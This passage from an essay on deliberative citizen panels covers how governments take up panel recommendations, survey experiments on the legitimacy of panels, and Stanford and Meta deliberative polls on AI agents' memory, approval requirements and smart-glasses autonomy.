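Both governments did what they had promised, and neither province changed its electoral system. The OECD's measure would count these as failures of implementation, but they are closer to successes on Lafont's view of legitimacy, since citizens heard the panel's advice and made the decision themselves. British Columbia's threshold is harder to defend, because a government that benefits from the existing rules can keep its promise and still make change unlikely by requiring a large majority. If a legislature put a panel's limit on AI agents to a vote, it would be important to set the threshold before anyone knew what the panel wanted.

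### Panels on technology and infrastructure

Cases about machines, power stations and laboratories are more relevant to AI agents than cases about electoral systems. In South Korea, President Moon Jae-in had promised in his 2017 election campaign to scrap two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Construction was already more than a quarter complete. He paused the work, set up an independent committee to run a deliberative panel, and committed to following the result.

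The committee recruited participants from a survey of about 20,000 people, and 471 took part to the end. They studied the question for a month and then met for three days. In the final survey, 59.5 percent wanted construction to resume and 40.5 percent wanted it to stop. The government restarted construction within days.

This is strong evidence of uptake because the answer went against the president's stated policy, so he can't have been choosing the advice he liked. The panel may have let him abandon an expensive promise without embarrassment, but a result of 40 to 60 the other way would have ended the project, and he had made such a result hard to ignore. On a broader question about energy policy, 53 percent of participants wanted the country to reduce its reliance on nuclear power, and the government cited that figure in support of its plan to phase out nuclear power.

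Texas offers the nearest precedent for companies. In the 1990s, the state's utility regulator required power companies to consult customers when planning for future demand. Between 1996 and 1998, eight companies did this through deliberative polls. On average, the share of participants willing to pay more each month for renewable energy rose from 52 to 84 percent. Several companies then added wind power to their plans, and in 1999 the state passed a law requiring 2,000 megawatts of new renewable capacity within ten years. Texas later became the country's largest producer of wind power.

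The polls only partly explain this, since Texas is windy and federal tax credits made turbines cheaper. The companies also had little reason to resist, because they were regulated monopolies that could generally recover approved costs from customers, and the participants had just said they were willing to pay. A company that sells AI agents has more reason to resist. If it has to ask users to approve every purchase, some will buy less or move to a competitor, and no regulator will let it charge more to make up the loss. The most transferable part of the Texas case is the regulator, which made the companies consult their customers and then reviewed their plans.

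Denmark kept panels as a regular part of its technology policy for longer than any other country. The Danish Board of Technology, which parliament had set up in the 1980s, ran them as consensus conferences. At each one, about 15 lay people prepared over two weekends, questioned experts in public for several days and wrote a report for parliament. The usual example of their influence is the first conference, on gene technology in 1987. Afterwards, parliament declined to fund work on genetically modified animals under a new research programme. It might have done so anyway, since many Danes were already uneasy about the technology.

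The conferences had a clear audience but no formal power, so they depended on politicians still finding them useful. In *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions*, Česnulaitytė finds that the conferences peaked between 1996 and 2000, and that technology panels in general became less common after 2005. The Board lost its state funding at the end of 2011 and continued as an independent foundation.

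### Whether governments pick the easy proposals

Critics suspect that authorities adopt the recommendations that suit them and quietly drop the rest. Font and colleagues tested this by following 571 proposals from 39 consultations that local councils in Andalusia, Catalonia and Madrid held between 2007 and 2011. Three to seven years later, researchers used official records, media reports and interviews with officials, politicians and participants to find out what had happened to each proposal. The councils had fully implemented 36 percent, partially implemented about a third and rejected about a third.

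These consultations included strategic plans, advisory councils and participatory budgets, in which residents decide how to spend part of a council's money. None was a deliberative panel chosen by lottery. But a council has much the same incentives whoever wrote the proposals it receives, and few studies of lottery-chosen panels follow so many proposals individually.

Font and colleagues estimated how each factor affected a proposal's chances while holding the others constant:

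| Type of proposal | Rejected | Changed or partly implemented | Fully implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits existing practice | 24% | 33% | 42% |
| Challenges existing practice | 40% | 34% | 26% |
| Low cost | 21% | 30% | 49% |
| High cost | 44% | 32% | 24% |
| Governing politicians and officials both strongly in favour | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| Only one of them strongly in favour, or neither | 50% | 33% | 17% |

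In the statistical model, strong support from both politicians and officials multiplied the odds of a better outcome by about five (e^1.625, where 1.625 is the model's coefficient for such support). A high cost divided the odds by more than four compared with no cost, and challenging existing practice divided them by about two and a half. Funding from outside the council also improved the odds. The municipality's wealth, size and experience with consultations made no clear difference.

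The suspicion is therefore largely correct. But half of the proposals without strong support from both groups still had some effect, and councils fully implemented about a quarter of those that challenged existing practice. Proposals also had a 45 percent chance of full implementation where the consultation had facilitators, outside consultants and good information, compared with 24 percent where it had none of these. Font and colleagues suggest that councils that invest in a good process are already committed to listening, in which case hiring a facilitator wouldn't by itself change a reluctant council's mind.

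Some of the measures depend on hindsight. Interviewees made most of the judgments about whether a proposal challenged existing practice, years after learning its fate, and an idea the council has since adopted may no longer seem very radical. The researchers also think their sample missed some of the worst consultations, which left no records. Many of the proposals were small, such as creating a walking trail, so the overall success rate is weak evidence about harder questions.

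Officials are most comfortable with proposals that benefit them. In 2026, a civic assembly in Lexington, Kentucky, recommended raising city council members' pay from a part-time rate to the average full-time wage. Pope reports that by August the recommendation had passed the first council stages toward an autumn ballot.

Cherry-picking makes a simple count of adopted recommendations misleading. A panel might give a company ten recommendations about its AI agent. Eight concern clearer menus, a help page and better explanations of each permission. The other two would stop the agent from opening credit accounts and require approval before it emails a stranger. If the company adopts the first eight and drops the last two, it can report 80 percent uptake without changing the agent's autonomy. A fair report would use a ranking of the recommendations by importance, made before the company replied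 and preferably by the panel members.

### What goes with high uptake

Narrow questions make it harder for a government to hide that it has evaded a panel's recommendation. The South Korean panel had one question with two possible answers, so anyone could see whether the government had complied. The French convention proposed 149 measures, and five years later researchers were still arguing about how many the government had followed. However, the OECD advises against using panels for binary questions because they do better on complex problems with several possible trade-offs. For example, a panel that can only accept or reject a €20 threshold can't propose that the agent should instead be able to cancel any order within an hour. One remedy would be for members to deliberate on a broad question and then condense their answer into a few specific rules.

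An advance promise also helps if it concerns something the commissioner controls. British Columbia promised a referendum and held one, whereas Macron promised an outcome that depended partly on parliament. Giraudet (2022), in a study of the French convention, calls for a stronger commitment structure to govern the follow-up to an assembly's proposals. But governments choose when to make such promises, and they are more likely to make them when they would accept either answer. The high uptake in South Korea may have come from the promise, the president's existing doubts, or both.

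Recommendations also need to name who should act. In Texas, each company consulted its own customers about its own plan, so responsibility was clear. If a panel on AI agents writes that "agents should keep a record of every purchase", the developer can wait for the shop, the shop for the regulator, and the regulator for a law. If the panel names the developer of a particular agent, people can tell who failed to carry out the recommendation.

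Early groundwork inside the government matters too. In the Scottish Government's *Public participation in policymaking*, interviewees routinely described preparatory policy work and contact with key officials as crucial to having an impact. Speakers at People Powered's webinar similarly recommended choosing questions that are already on the political agenda, that politicians are willing to act on, and that have left elected bodies stuck. This is sound advice for raising uptake, but organisers who take only questions on which politicians are willing to act will have an excellent record and seldom make anybody in power do something unwelcome. Politicians could be unwilling to act on limits on AI agents in precisely the cases where companies have the most to lose.

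### Permanent bodies and the duty to reply

A permanent citizens' body can follow up on a panel's recommendations after the panel has disbanded. In the German-speaking region of East Belgium, a permanent Citizens' Council of 24 people chosen by lottery picks the topics, according to the OECD's *Institutionalising public deliberation*. Members serve for 18 months, and a third are replaced every six months. For each topic, a separate panel of 25 to 50 people meets at least three times over three months and writes recommendations. The regional parliament must debate these at least twice, and the Council monitors what the parliament does about them. Parliamentary staff work full time on organising the process.

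Because the Council sets the agenda, the government can't confine panels to questions that suit it. The parliament still decides what to adopt and can reject every recommendation after holding both debates, but it has to do so in public.

Brussels involves politicians earlier. Its deliberative committees combine 45 randomly chosen residents with 15 members of parliament, who later help follow up on the recommendations. The residents vote in secret and the politicians vote in public. Government and parliament must respond to every recommendation, and the committee reconvenes for a day to hear the results. Taking part should give at least some politicians a stake in the proposals, which was one of the strongest predictors of success in Spain. But it also lets experienced politicians influence what the residents recommend, so a committee might get a larger share of its recommendations adopted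 by asking for less.

Institutionalised panels are still uncommon but are spreading. The OECD's *Innovative public participation* counts 41 in 2023, up from 22 in 2020, out of 733 processes in its database. Follow-up on ordinary panels is patchy. In the 103 cases where the OECD knew how the authority had responded, two-thirds of authorities discussed the recommendations with participants in person, but only a quarter both replied publicly and contacted participants directly afterwards.

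Paris is required to reply in writing when its permanent assembly of 100 residents submits recommendations, at once and again a year later. The first reply can contain little more than intentions, but by the second the city must report what it has done.

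## Surveys: whether people outside the room accept a panel's decision

Paris replies to the 100 residents in its permanent assembly, but about two million others took no part, and some of them will dislike whatever the assembly and the city agree on. Researchers use surveys to measure perceived legitimacy, meaning whether people in this position accept the decision anyway.

Asking people whether they approve of citizens' assemblies reveals little, because one supporter may like that members are chosen by lottery and another may expect the assembly to agree with her. Researchers therefore describe a panel to respondents and randomly vary its details. If respondents who read about a binding panel rate it lower than those who read about an advisory one, the difference must be due to that detail or to chance.

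### How the experiments work

In a *scenario experiment*, each person reads one account of a decision and rates it. Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022), in *Scaling Up?*, ran one with 1,309 Irish citizens. They first asked whether respondents wanted a basic income of €200 a week for every adult, paid for by higher taxes. Respondents then read a fictitious account of how Ireland had settled the question. A third read that no panel took part, a third that a panel agreed with them, and a third that it disagreed. Half read that parliament made the final decision, and half that voters did in a referendum. The decision always went against the respondent, because people who get their way tend to accept a decision however it was made.

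In a *conjoint experiment*, people compare panels side by side. Goldberg and Bächtiger (2022), in *Catching the ‘Deliberative Wave’?*, showed 2,039 German residents six pairs of panels and asked which one in each pair they preferred. A computer picked each panel's features at random. It had about 20, 150 or 500 members, chosen by lottery or self-selected, with or without politicians among them. It could advise officials, advise voters before a referendum, or make a binding decision, and its conclusion could match the respondent's own view or contradict it. Over thousands of comparisons the other features even out, so the effect of any one feature is a subtraction:

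effect of binding power = share of binding panels chosen − share of advisory panels chosen

Most people know little about such panels, so respondents first watched a short video and read arguments for and against the main features.

### Panels, politicians and experts

People say they trust panels more than politicians. Goldberg, Lindell and Bächtiger (2024), in *Empowered Minipublics for Democratic Renewal?*, surveyed about 2,000 people per country in the United States, Ireland and Finland. On a scale from 1 to 7, average trust was 3.3 for politicians, 3.8 for government and parliament, and 4.5 for panels. The comparison favors panels, though, because respondents had watched politicians for years, while fewer than 5 percent had ever taken part in a panel and 40 to 50 percent had never heard of one.

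Citizen panels add less to a decision's perceived legitimacy than experts do. Graham (2026), in *Deliberative, Representative, or Both?*, asked 2,376 people to rate decisions on 42 policy issues, varying where policymakers had sought advice. People rated decisions that drew on a citizens' assembly as more legitimate than those made without outside advice, but expert advice and consultations raised legitimacy more. Only opinion polling lowered it. Stressing that the assembly deliberated, that it was representative, or both made no noticeable difference, although theorists argue about these two features most. In Italy, Vittori et al. (2024) found that people liked referendums best and also favoured consulting experts before parliament decides.

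Written consultations rated well, even though an organised group can flood one far more easily than it can capture a panel chosen by lottery. Anyone can respond to a consultation, which looks fair, so these ratings may measure how fair a process looks rather than how well it resists manipulation.

Graham's experiment compares panels and experts as advisers, so it doesn't show whether people would rather have a panel or an expert agency make the decision. It also omits the comparison that matters most for AI agents, between a panel and the company that sells the agent.

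### Advice or binding power

People mildly prefer advisory panels to binding ones. In Germany, binding power made respondents about 2.5 percentage points less likely to choose a panel. In the later three-country study, the effect was 4.1 points, and the results were almost identical across the countries despite their different levels of political trust and experience with panels. An effect of 4 points means that people might choose an advisory panel 52 percent of the time and a binding one 48 percent. Goldberg and colleagues say that this doesn't amount to a general rejection of binding panels. The preference fits Lafont's objection to blind deference, but respondents may have had other reasons for it.

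Respondents also wanted safeguards. They preferred panels chosen by lottery to self-selected ones, panels of about 500 people to panels of about 20, and recommendations with 71 percent support to those with 52 percent. In the three-country study, they were 5.7 percentage points more likely to choose a panel on which citizens deliberated with politicians, civil servants and stakeholders than a panel made up only of citizens. Following this last preference would be risky for panels on AI agents, since the stakeholders would include the companies whose products the panel might restrict.

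Some groups are more open to binding panels. Germans who were unhappy with their political system were mostly indifferent between binding and advisory ones. In the three-country study, people who trusted other citizens to make political decisions objected less to binding power, and so did the 264 respondents who had served on a panel. Most people refuse an invitation to serve, so those who accepted probably favored panels more to begin with. Their answers therefore don't show that experience would make the public more open to binding panels.

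A panel's topic also matters. Germans were less likely to choose a panel on cryptocurrency than one on foreign aid or cutting emissions, and Goldberg and Bächtiger suggest that people may doubt whether lay members can handle highly technical questions. If so, a panel on when an agent may spend its user's money would probably seem more credible than one on how software should authenticate a payment, even if both led to the same rule.

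### When people dislike the result

The Irish experiment tests acceptance directly, because everyone in it lost. These are the average ratings on a scale from 0 to 10, calculated from Germann and colleagues' estimates:

| How Ireland decided against the respondent | Fairness | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament, no panel | 4.7 | 5.5 |
| Parliament, overruling a panel that agreed with the respondent | 5.0 | 5.6 |
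| Parliament, following a panel that disagreed with the respondent | 5.9 | 6.3 |
| Referendum, no panel | 6.3 | 6.8 |
| Referendum, overruling a panel that agreed with the respondent | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| Referendum, following a panel that disagreed with the respondent | 6.9 | 7.1 |

A panel can therefore make an unwelcome decision easier to accept, provided the decision follows the panel's advice. A referendum increases acceptance more, even without a panel. The panel's effect came entirely from people with low trust in politicians.

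The experiment can't fully show why following the panel helps. Losers may accept the decision because they approve of governments that listen to citizens. They may also doubt their own position after learning that a group of ordinary people studied the question and disagreed with them. Since the respondent always loses, a government that follows the panel is always following one that disagreed with the respondent, so the two explanations can't be separated.

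Graham's results are less encouraging. Outside advice raised perceived legitimacy most among people who disliked the policy, but it didn't make them more willing to accept the outcome. Graham covered 42 issues, while Germann and colleagues covered only one, in Ireland, where assemblies are unusually prominent. The gain in acceptance they found may therefore not carry over to AI agents. The two studies' results are more alike on referendums. Graham found that advice added nothing to referendums, and in Ireland a panel whose advice prevailed also seemed to add less to a referendum than to a parliamentary vote, though that difference could be due to chance.

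Ignoring a panel may be worse than never convening one. Germann and colleagues found no such backlash, but Van Dijk and Lefevere did in *Can the use of minipublics backfire?* (2026, first published in 2022), a study of 3,102 people in Belgium. Political support was higher than without a panel if the government adopted the panel's recommendations in full, and lower if it didn't adopt them. The studies differed in country, policy and what they measured, so the risk is uncertain. Still, a company that expects to reject most of a panel's advice on its agents has some reason not to ask for it.

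Other studies find that people judge a panel partly by what it decides. In Germany, respondents were 6.5 points more likely to prefer a panel if its result matched their own view, an effect more than twice as large as the penalty for binding power. Across 15 Western European countries, Pilet et al. (2023) found that support for assemblies varied with the policy people expected from them.

People on the losing side also care who sat on the panel. In a second Irish experiment on basic income, with 1,308 people, a panel that closely matched the population raised both perceived fairness and acceptance by about 60 percent of a standard deviation, which is a large effect for a few sentences of text. The gain in fairness fell by about half when the respondent's opponents were overrepresented by 5 percentage points, and vanished at 20 points. In the hypothetical panel from the section on recruitment,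 supporters of freer AI agents held 100 of the 150 seats instead of 75, so they would be overrepresented by 17 points. Opponents who learned of this would have little reason to think better of the decision because a panel had made it.

Publishing a panel's reasons may help outsiders accept its decision. Himmelroos, Jäske and Setälä (2025), in *Public trust in advisory mini-publics*, told 2,992 Finns about a real citizens' jury that had advised the environment ministry on climate policy in 2021. Reading the jury's recommendations and arguments increased trust in it. Information about who organised the jury, how its members were recruited and how they learned about the subject had no overall effect, although some of it reassured people critical of ambitious climate policies. An organiser with one page to explain a limit on AI agents should probably use most of it to give the reasons for the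 limit.

### Who should make the rules for AI

Recent surveys show that Americans don't want to leave AI safety to the companies. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (July 2026) reports on a June survey of 1,690 US adults. Asked about the rules AI companies propose for their own industry, 43 percent said they mainly benefit the companies, 9 percent said they mainly protect the public, 15 percent saw both motives equally, and 33 percent were unsure. If the government and a company disagree about safety, 49 percent wanted the government to have the final say, 16 percent wanted the company to have it, and 35 percent were unsure. Eighty-nine percent supported independent review of the most powerful systems before release.

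Klaus, Baldassare and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,601 California adults for the *Carnegie California AI Survey* and found support for involving civil society, industry, government and universities in setting safety guardrails. Respondents wanted companies to help write the rules even though 59 percent didn't trust them to protect personal data.

The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* came closer to measuring informed opinion. In summer 2025, it gave 1,202 US adults a briefing and arguments from both sides, much like a deliberative poll but without the discussion. Afterwards, 79 percent wanted AI programs that make important decisions about people, in areas such as healthcare and banking, to pass a government test before being used, and 78 percent wanted the government to be able to audit programs already in use.

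None of these published results concerns citizen panels. Verasight's question about who should have the final say offered the government and companies as options, the Program for Public Consultation asked about government powers, and the groups that Klaus and colleagues list don't include citizens chosen by lottery. The surveys also deal mostly with AI in general, although the Collective Intelligence Project's Global Dialogues survey covers agents. Distrust of companies doesn't show support for panels, because someone who distrusts Meta may prefer a regulator and trust a panel of 150 strangers no more than Meta.

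A scenario experiment could fill this gap fairly cheaply. Researchers would first ask people whether a shopping agent should need approval for every purchase over €20. Respondents would then read that a company, a regulator, a group of experts or a citizen panel had decided the question, either as they wished or against their wishes. The four decision-makers and two results would make eight versions. Comparing the four versions in which respondents don't get their way would show whose decisions people accept most readily when they disagree with them.

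### Panels that use AI

A panel on AI agents might use AI to moderate discussions or summarise what members said, and this could reduce public support for it. In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) randomly assigned 1,850 people in Germany to read that either AI or humans would carry out such tasks. People who read about AI were less willing to take part and expected the deliberation to be worse. This negative effect was larger among people who saw AI as risky and smaller among those who thought it benefited society.

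This could bias the result of a panel on AI autonomy, whereas for most subjects it would only be a problem of turnout. If an organiser announces an AI moderator, the people most worried about AI may be the first to decline, which would tilt the panel towards giving agents more freedom. The finding also complicates Fishkin's hopes for automated moderators. But the respondents were reacting to a description, and people who have used an AI moderator might mind it less. Until someone tests that, human facilitators are the safer choice for this subject.

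### Why acceptance isn't a right to decide

Acceptance matters in practice. If most users think a limit on their agents is unfair, they will look for ways around it, and politicians will promise to repeal it. But the surveys can't show whether a panel had the right to set the limit.

People can accept a process because they know little about it. In the first Irish experiment, 22 percent of respondents couldn't correctly say whether a panel had been involved, although they had read about the decision minutes earlier. The main results held among those who remembered, but the ratings may be first impressions that a little more information would change. The real Irish assembly of 2016 to 2018 over-represented highly educated and better-off people, and the Irish media hardly discussed this imbalance. Judging by the second Irish experiment, some people who accepted that assembly would have thought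 less of it had they known.

Learning more about a panel doesn't always help people judge it on its merits, either. In *Do Voters Trust Deliberative Minipublics?*, Már and Gastil (2021) studied panels in three US states that examine a ballot measure and write a statement for voters. On average, respondents were unsure about these panels or leaned towards distrust. According to Himmelroos and colleagues, people thought a panel less legitimate after learning that it had heard advocates for and against the measure. Hearing both sides is part of any fair procedure, but an organiser who cared only about ratings would have a reason to hide this step or even drop it.

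A panel can also be right to make an unpopular decision. Suppose a legislature authorises a panel to decide whether agents may email strangers without approval, and the panel passes all five tests. The panel requires approval for each message because shopkeepers and other recipients can't opt out. Users far outnumber the people who complain about such messages, and a survey finds that 70 percent of the public dislikes the rule. This result would give the legislature good reason to reread the panel's arguments and perhaps reopen the question, but it wouldn't show that the panel had exceeded its authority.

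## Deliberative polls on AI agents and automated decisions

Researchers who study perceived legitimacy mostly ask people to imagine a panel, but Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab has been running real ones on AI since October 2024. Its deliberative polls have covered how agents should treat their users, a Colorado law about automated decisions, which tasks people would hand to an agent, and smart glasses that could decide when to record. Companies with a commercial interest in the answers were partners in most of these polls, so the polls provide evidence about what happens when companies help convene a panel, as well as about informed opinion on autonomy.

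### Meta's forums before agents

Meta traces its deliberative polls, which it calls Community Forums, to a 2022 pilot on climate misinformation with 257 participants and a forum the same year on bullying in the metaverse, its virtual worlds. In 2023, a forum asked 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States what principles should guide chatbots. Democracy Technologies calls the collaboration the first in which a private company initiated a deliberative poll to collect opinions relevant to its own products. The Texas power companies had used the method in the 1990s, but only after their regulator told them to consult customers.

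The forums take place by video in groups of eight to ten. Software developed at Stanford moderates them. It manages the speaker queue, prompts quiet participants to talk, intervenes when someone is uncivil and moves the group through the agenda.

### October 2024: memory and initiative

The 2024 forum was the first on AI agents. It had about 900 participants in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. The lab recruited a sample in each country, and each sample deliberated separately, so the forum was in effect five polls averaging about 177 people each. About 1,000 other people served as controls.

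Participants considered 19 proposals about what agents should remember, how much initiative they should take and how open they should be. *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a brief from CDDRL, the Stanford centre that houses the lab, summarises the results. Participants preferred that users actively choose what an agent remembers, rather than having memory on by default or being asked only once. They wanted agents to ask clarifying questions before producing anything, and they were less comfortable with an agent completing tasks by itself if the user couldn't see what it was doing.

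They were also more willing to let an agent help with a user's personal relationships if the other person knew about it. This is one of the few results that concern people other than the user. A rule based on it would require that the shopkeeper be told an agent had written to her, but wouldn't give her a right to refuse the message.

Participants became more positive about AI in general. The lab combined three questions about whether AI has a positive impact on people's everyday life, work and personal life:

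| Country | Positive before | Positive after |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 77.2% | 88.7% |
| Turkey | 76.0% | 87.8% |
| Saudi Arabia | 75.5% | 83.9% |
| India | 71.3% | 83.1% |
| South Africa | 62.7% | 63.8% |

These figures, from a later report by the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026), cover participants only and don't subtract the change among the controls. Participants also started using AI more. In Turkey, the share who had used it rose from nearly 70 percent to 84 percent. After the forum, fewer people agreed that more proactive agents are intrusive, a result that favored the commercial interests of a company planning to sell such agents.

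The organisers' accounts of the forum differ in emphasis. Stanford CDDRL puts consent, transparency and control first. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* concludes that the public in these countries broadly supports "a vision for personalized AI", and predicts "personal superintelligence".

Stanford and Meta also describe participants' support for agent memory slightly differently, which matters in practice. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*, participants supported agents remembering past conversations "especially if" users had transparency and controls, while Meta says "as long as" they had them. Stanford's wording implies that many people would accept an agent's memory even without controls, and Meta's implies that they wouldn't. A panel's advice on a default setting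 needs to be more exact, with separate percentages for memory with and without the controls.

### October 2025: review after an automated decision

A year later, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab held a poll on the Colorado AI Act, a state law passed in 2024. The lab's page on the event, *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, lists a national sample of 202 participants and a separate Colorado sample of 52, with control groups of 273 and 67. Participants discussed AI in workplaces, healthcare and housing, consumer rights, and the legal responsibilities of companies that develop and deploy AI systems. The page does not report how opinions changed.

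The law dealt with software that makes predictions about people, such as a program that scores applicants for a flat, and not with generative AI. Its main oversight requirement gave people rights after a decision, instead of requiring a human to approve it first. As the Future of Privacy Forum explains, a person who received an adverse decision from a high-risk system was entitled to a statement of reasons, a chance to correct the data and, if feasible, an appeal to a human. A person would therefore check the software's decision only if somebody complained.

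Requiring approval before an AI agent acts protects the agent's user, while a right to human review afterwards protects other people affected by the decision. An agent that screens tenants for a landlord would raise both issues. The landlord can approve or reject the agent's choices, but an applicant can't, so a right to review may be all the law can offer her. That right helps her little if the landlord has let the flat to someone else by the time she wins. A panel that discussed only what the landlord should approve would miss the applicant's problem.

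The Colorado sample mattered most, because only Coloradans would live under the law as citizens of the state, but it was also the least adequate. It had just 52 people, and even a perfectly random sample of that size has a margin of error of about 14 points, compared with about 7 for the national sample.

Colorado's legislature then rewrote the law in 2026. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) explains that the new version drops the duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination and relies on existing discrimination law instead. Companies that deploy the systems no longer have to write a detailed risk management policy or complete a lengthy impact assessment. The legislature seems to have kept human review, however. According to the Colorado General Assembly's summary, a 2026 bill on automated decisions lets people request "meaningful human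 review and reconsideration" after an adverse outcome.

Legislators faced much stronger pressure from other sources than from the poll's 254 participants. The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* reports that the Trump administration had criticised the law and that critics blamed it for the technology company Palantir's decision to move its headquarters from Denver to Miami. The working group that unanimously backed a replacement included the head of the state's chamber of commerce. Any influence the poll had on the result would be hard to detect.

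### November 2025: the Industry-Wide Forum

The Industry-Wide Forum is the most direct attempt so far to find out what informed people want from AI agents. It brought together 503 people from the United States and India, and six companies took part: Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They became more open to these uses if agents had safeguards for privacy or user control, such as requiring approval before finalising an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that participants consistently prioritised being told when they were dealing with an agent.

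Meta describes people as more open to "agent autonomy" if they keep final approval. This reverses the result on Feng and colleagues' scale, where an agent that must get approval before it acts is at level 4, not level 5. Participants were willing to let agents take on a wider range of tasks if the agents' autonomy was capped. A company would be misusing the forum's results if it cited them to justify an agent that moves money without asking.

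However, the finding leaves most of the detail to the companies. Both accounts report it without percentages, so "more open" could describe a narrow majority or nearly everyone. They also don't define a high-risk financial task. Financial tasks range from buying a €15 phone charger to taking out a loan, and a developer could set the threshold for approval at €20 or €2,000 and say that it was following the forum.

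Participants in both countries wanted agents to adapt to local culture by asking users about their norms rather than guessing from their location or language. Asking would help where one default doesn't suit many countries, since an agent could ask a German and an Indian user how formal its messages should be. It wouldn't help a hotelkeeper in Kenya who receives an agent's messages, because they would be written to suit the sender.

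### A vote on three levels of autonomy

Also in November 2025, Meta and the lab held a forum on AI wearables, mainly smart glasses. The forum came closer than the other polls to putting an autonomy level to a vote. The 319 American participants rated three ways for the glasses to decide when to capture what the wearer sees and hears. The options correspond roughly to the observer, approver and operator roles in Feng and colleagues' scale.

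| How the glasses capture content | Support before | Support after | Opposition before | Opposition after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They decide alone, without the wearer | 18.2% | 16.0% | 54.7% | 72.7% |
| They decide what to capture, but ask first | 41.3% | 46.0% | 29.4% | 32.9% |
| They capture only when the wearer tells them to | 72.5% | 85.5% | 8.5% | 3.4% |

The main change in the first row is an 18-point rise in opposition to glasses that decide alone. After the forum, the share of participants with no opinion on these glasses had fallen from 13.3 to 3.9 percent, and the share in the middle from 13.8 to 7.4 percent. For glasses that ask first, support and opposition both grew as people made up their minds, and the average rating hardly changed.

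The participants' reasons are more useful than the percentages for writing a rule. They objected that constant processing "disrespect[s] other people that may not want to be captured", and worried about leaks of their own data. But they supported automatic capture in emergencies, and for disabled people who would otherwise have to grant permission all day to have text read aloud or speech transcribed. A panel that wrote its own recommendations could have turned these views into a ban with two exceptions. Because this was a deliberative poll, the exceptions appear in the transcripts but not in the results.

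Participants also rated each option separately, so they didn't have to choose between them. At least 31.5 percent must have supported both asking first and capturing only on command, because support for the two options adds up to 131.5 percent. The poll doesn't show which of the two these people would pick if Meta could build only one.

The lab repeated the questions for a future ten years away in which many people wear AI glasses. The order of preference was the same, with 82.6 percent for control by the wearer and 16.2 percent for glasses that decide alone. Many participants thought the technology would be better at managing itself by then, but this didn't make them want it to. So the public may not want to relax a panel's limit on autonomy as the products improve, though the limit should probably still have a review date.

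The forum also asked who should make the rules, but did not offer a citizen panel as an option. For public places, 67.9 percent of the Americans wanted people to decide for themselves according to social norms, up from 59.2 percent. Government rules had 38.9 percent support and company rules had 23.9 percent. The share who wanted no rules fell from 35.8 percent to 24.3 percent. In workplaces and schools, 80.4 percent wanted the institution to decide, up from 62.7 percent.

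Participants in India, by contrast, slightly preferred governments to set the rules for public places, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Deliberative Democracy Lab Releases Findings on Public Attitudes Toward AI Wearables*. Participants in both countries wanted wearers to control recording, so they agreed more on the level of autonomy than on who has the authority to set it. An international panel might find it easier to recommend a limit than to get people to accept its right to impose one.

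### What a survey without deliberation found

The Collective Intelligence Project's Global Dialogues offer a comparison because they ask people in many countries about AI without a deliberative poll. The sixth round, with more than a thousand participants, was about agents. The project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports that around eight in ten preferred systems that ask permission in high-stakes settings, such as handling money or suggesting medical actions, even if this made the systems slower. Among people who use AI daily at work, 94 percent wanted a human to step in when AI makes a mistake. Three-quarters of respondents thought automatic refunds for financial mistakes were very important.

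This finding agrees with the Industry-Wide Forum's but doesn't independently confirm it, because the Collective Intelligence Project developed the survey in close partnership with the forum, advised the companies and helped to vet the briefing. The agreement also raises doubts about how much deliberation contributed. If people already want agents to ask before doing anything risky, a company could learn this from an ordinary survey. Deliberation would be worth the extra effort if it settled harder questions, such as how much inconvenience people would accept or which exceptions they would allow.

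Eight in ten people in the survey want agents to ask permission, but only 46 percent of the forum's participants supported glasses that ask. The two questions involved different stakes and different alternatives. The survey compared asking with acting faster, whereas the forum also offered glasses that wait for a command. Glasses that ask first have to watch everything to know when to ask, just as an agent that requests approval before it sends an email has already read the inbox. An approval rule therefore does little for people who mainly want to limit what an AI system sees, and a panel should vote on access separately.

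Hardly any respondents had tried what they were judging, since the survey also found that almost nobody let AI handle their finances. People who say they would accept a slower agent may feel differently after 40 approval requests in a week. A panel could test this by having members use an agent for two weeks, some approving every purchase and others using a spending cap, before recommending either.

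### What participants understood

The lab tested the American participants in the wearables forum on five facts about AI, before and after:

| Question | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| What frontier AI is | 51.2% | 78.7% |
| What AI wearables are | 46.1% | 60.3% |
| What a hallucination is | 38.4% | 55.0% |
| How AI models learn | 40.0% | 47.2% |
| What data language models use | 12.0% | 13.4% |

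Participants in the 2024 forum still found some technical points difficult after deliberating, including hallucinations, which are false or nonsensical outputs.

Some of these gaps don't matter for setting limits. A person can decide whether an agent should ask before spending €50 without knowing what data went into the model. Hallucination does matter, because a user who approves a purchase based on a refund policy the agent invented is only formally in control. After the forum, 45 percent of participants still couldn't say what a hallucination is, so many of them probably didn't allow for this when they rated glasses that ask permission. Organisers could let members watch an agent make such a mistake, which would probably teach them more than a definition.

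### Who wrote the questions

The strongest objection to company-convened panels is that the company can influence the outcome by choosing what the panel discusses, even if the briefing is balanced. The guiding questions for the 2024 forum included how agents should "provide proactive, personalized experiences", which presupposes that they should. The Industry-Wide Forum asked where users see the most value in AI agents, but not where they see the most harm. These questions fall short of the neutral wording that DemocracyNext recommends.

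Meta's rules for choosing topics narrow the agenda further. It considers a topic suitable if it is significant, difficult and broad enough to affect a whole area of governance, "not just a single product". The breadth requirement has some justification, since a forum takes months to organise and a product may have changed by the time the forum meets. But it excludes the questions on which a panel could most easily hold Meta to account, such as whether Muse should be able to read a user's inbox.

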